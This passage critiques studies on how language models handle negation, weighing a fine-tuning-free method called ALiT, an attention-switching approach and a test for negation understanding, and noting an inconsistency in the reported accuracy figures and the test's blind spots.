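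The ALiT figures do not fit well with its main results, though, because an overall rate of 85% or 97% cannot be an average of 40.2% and 67.1%. The researchers may have weighted the benchmarks differently in the two analyses, or one set of figures may be wrong. The comparison supports the claim that ALiT avoids the worst effect of fine-tuning, but the size of the remaining problem is uncertain.

ALiT's success also only partly supports the explanation behind it. The method took its replacements from the model's response to "not", and they were nearly always of the right kind, so that response must already have contained useful information. But the comparison did not include a version of ALiT with the same margin for every question, so it does not show that adjusting for confidence matters. Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy on negated prompts without any training, by switching off late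 attention. Strengthening the effect of "not" and weakening what competes with it can have the same result, so neither method shows whether the original errors came from a weak effect or from strong competition.

A false answer can also pass Yoon and colleagues' test, as when a model switches from "actor" to "singer" for someone who is both.

Their test also cannot distinguish a model that understands "not" from one that has learned to change its answer whenever the word appears. The original answer becomes wrong in every negated pair, and the penalty for unwanted changes applies only to questions without a negation. A question such as "What is not only the capital of Spain but also its largest city?" would tell the two models apart, because the answer is still "Madrid".
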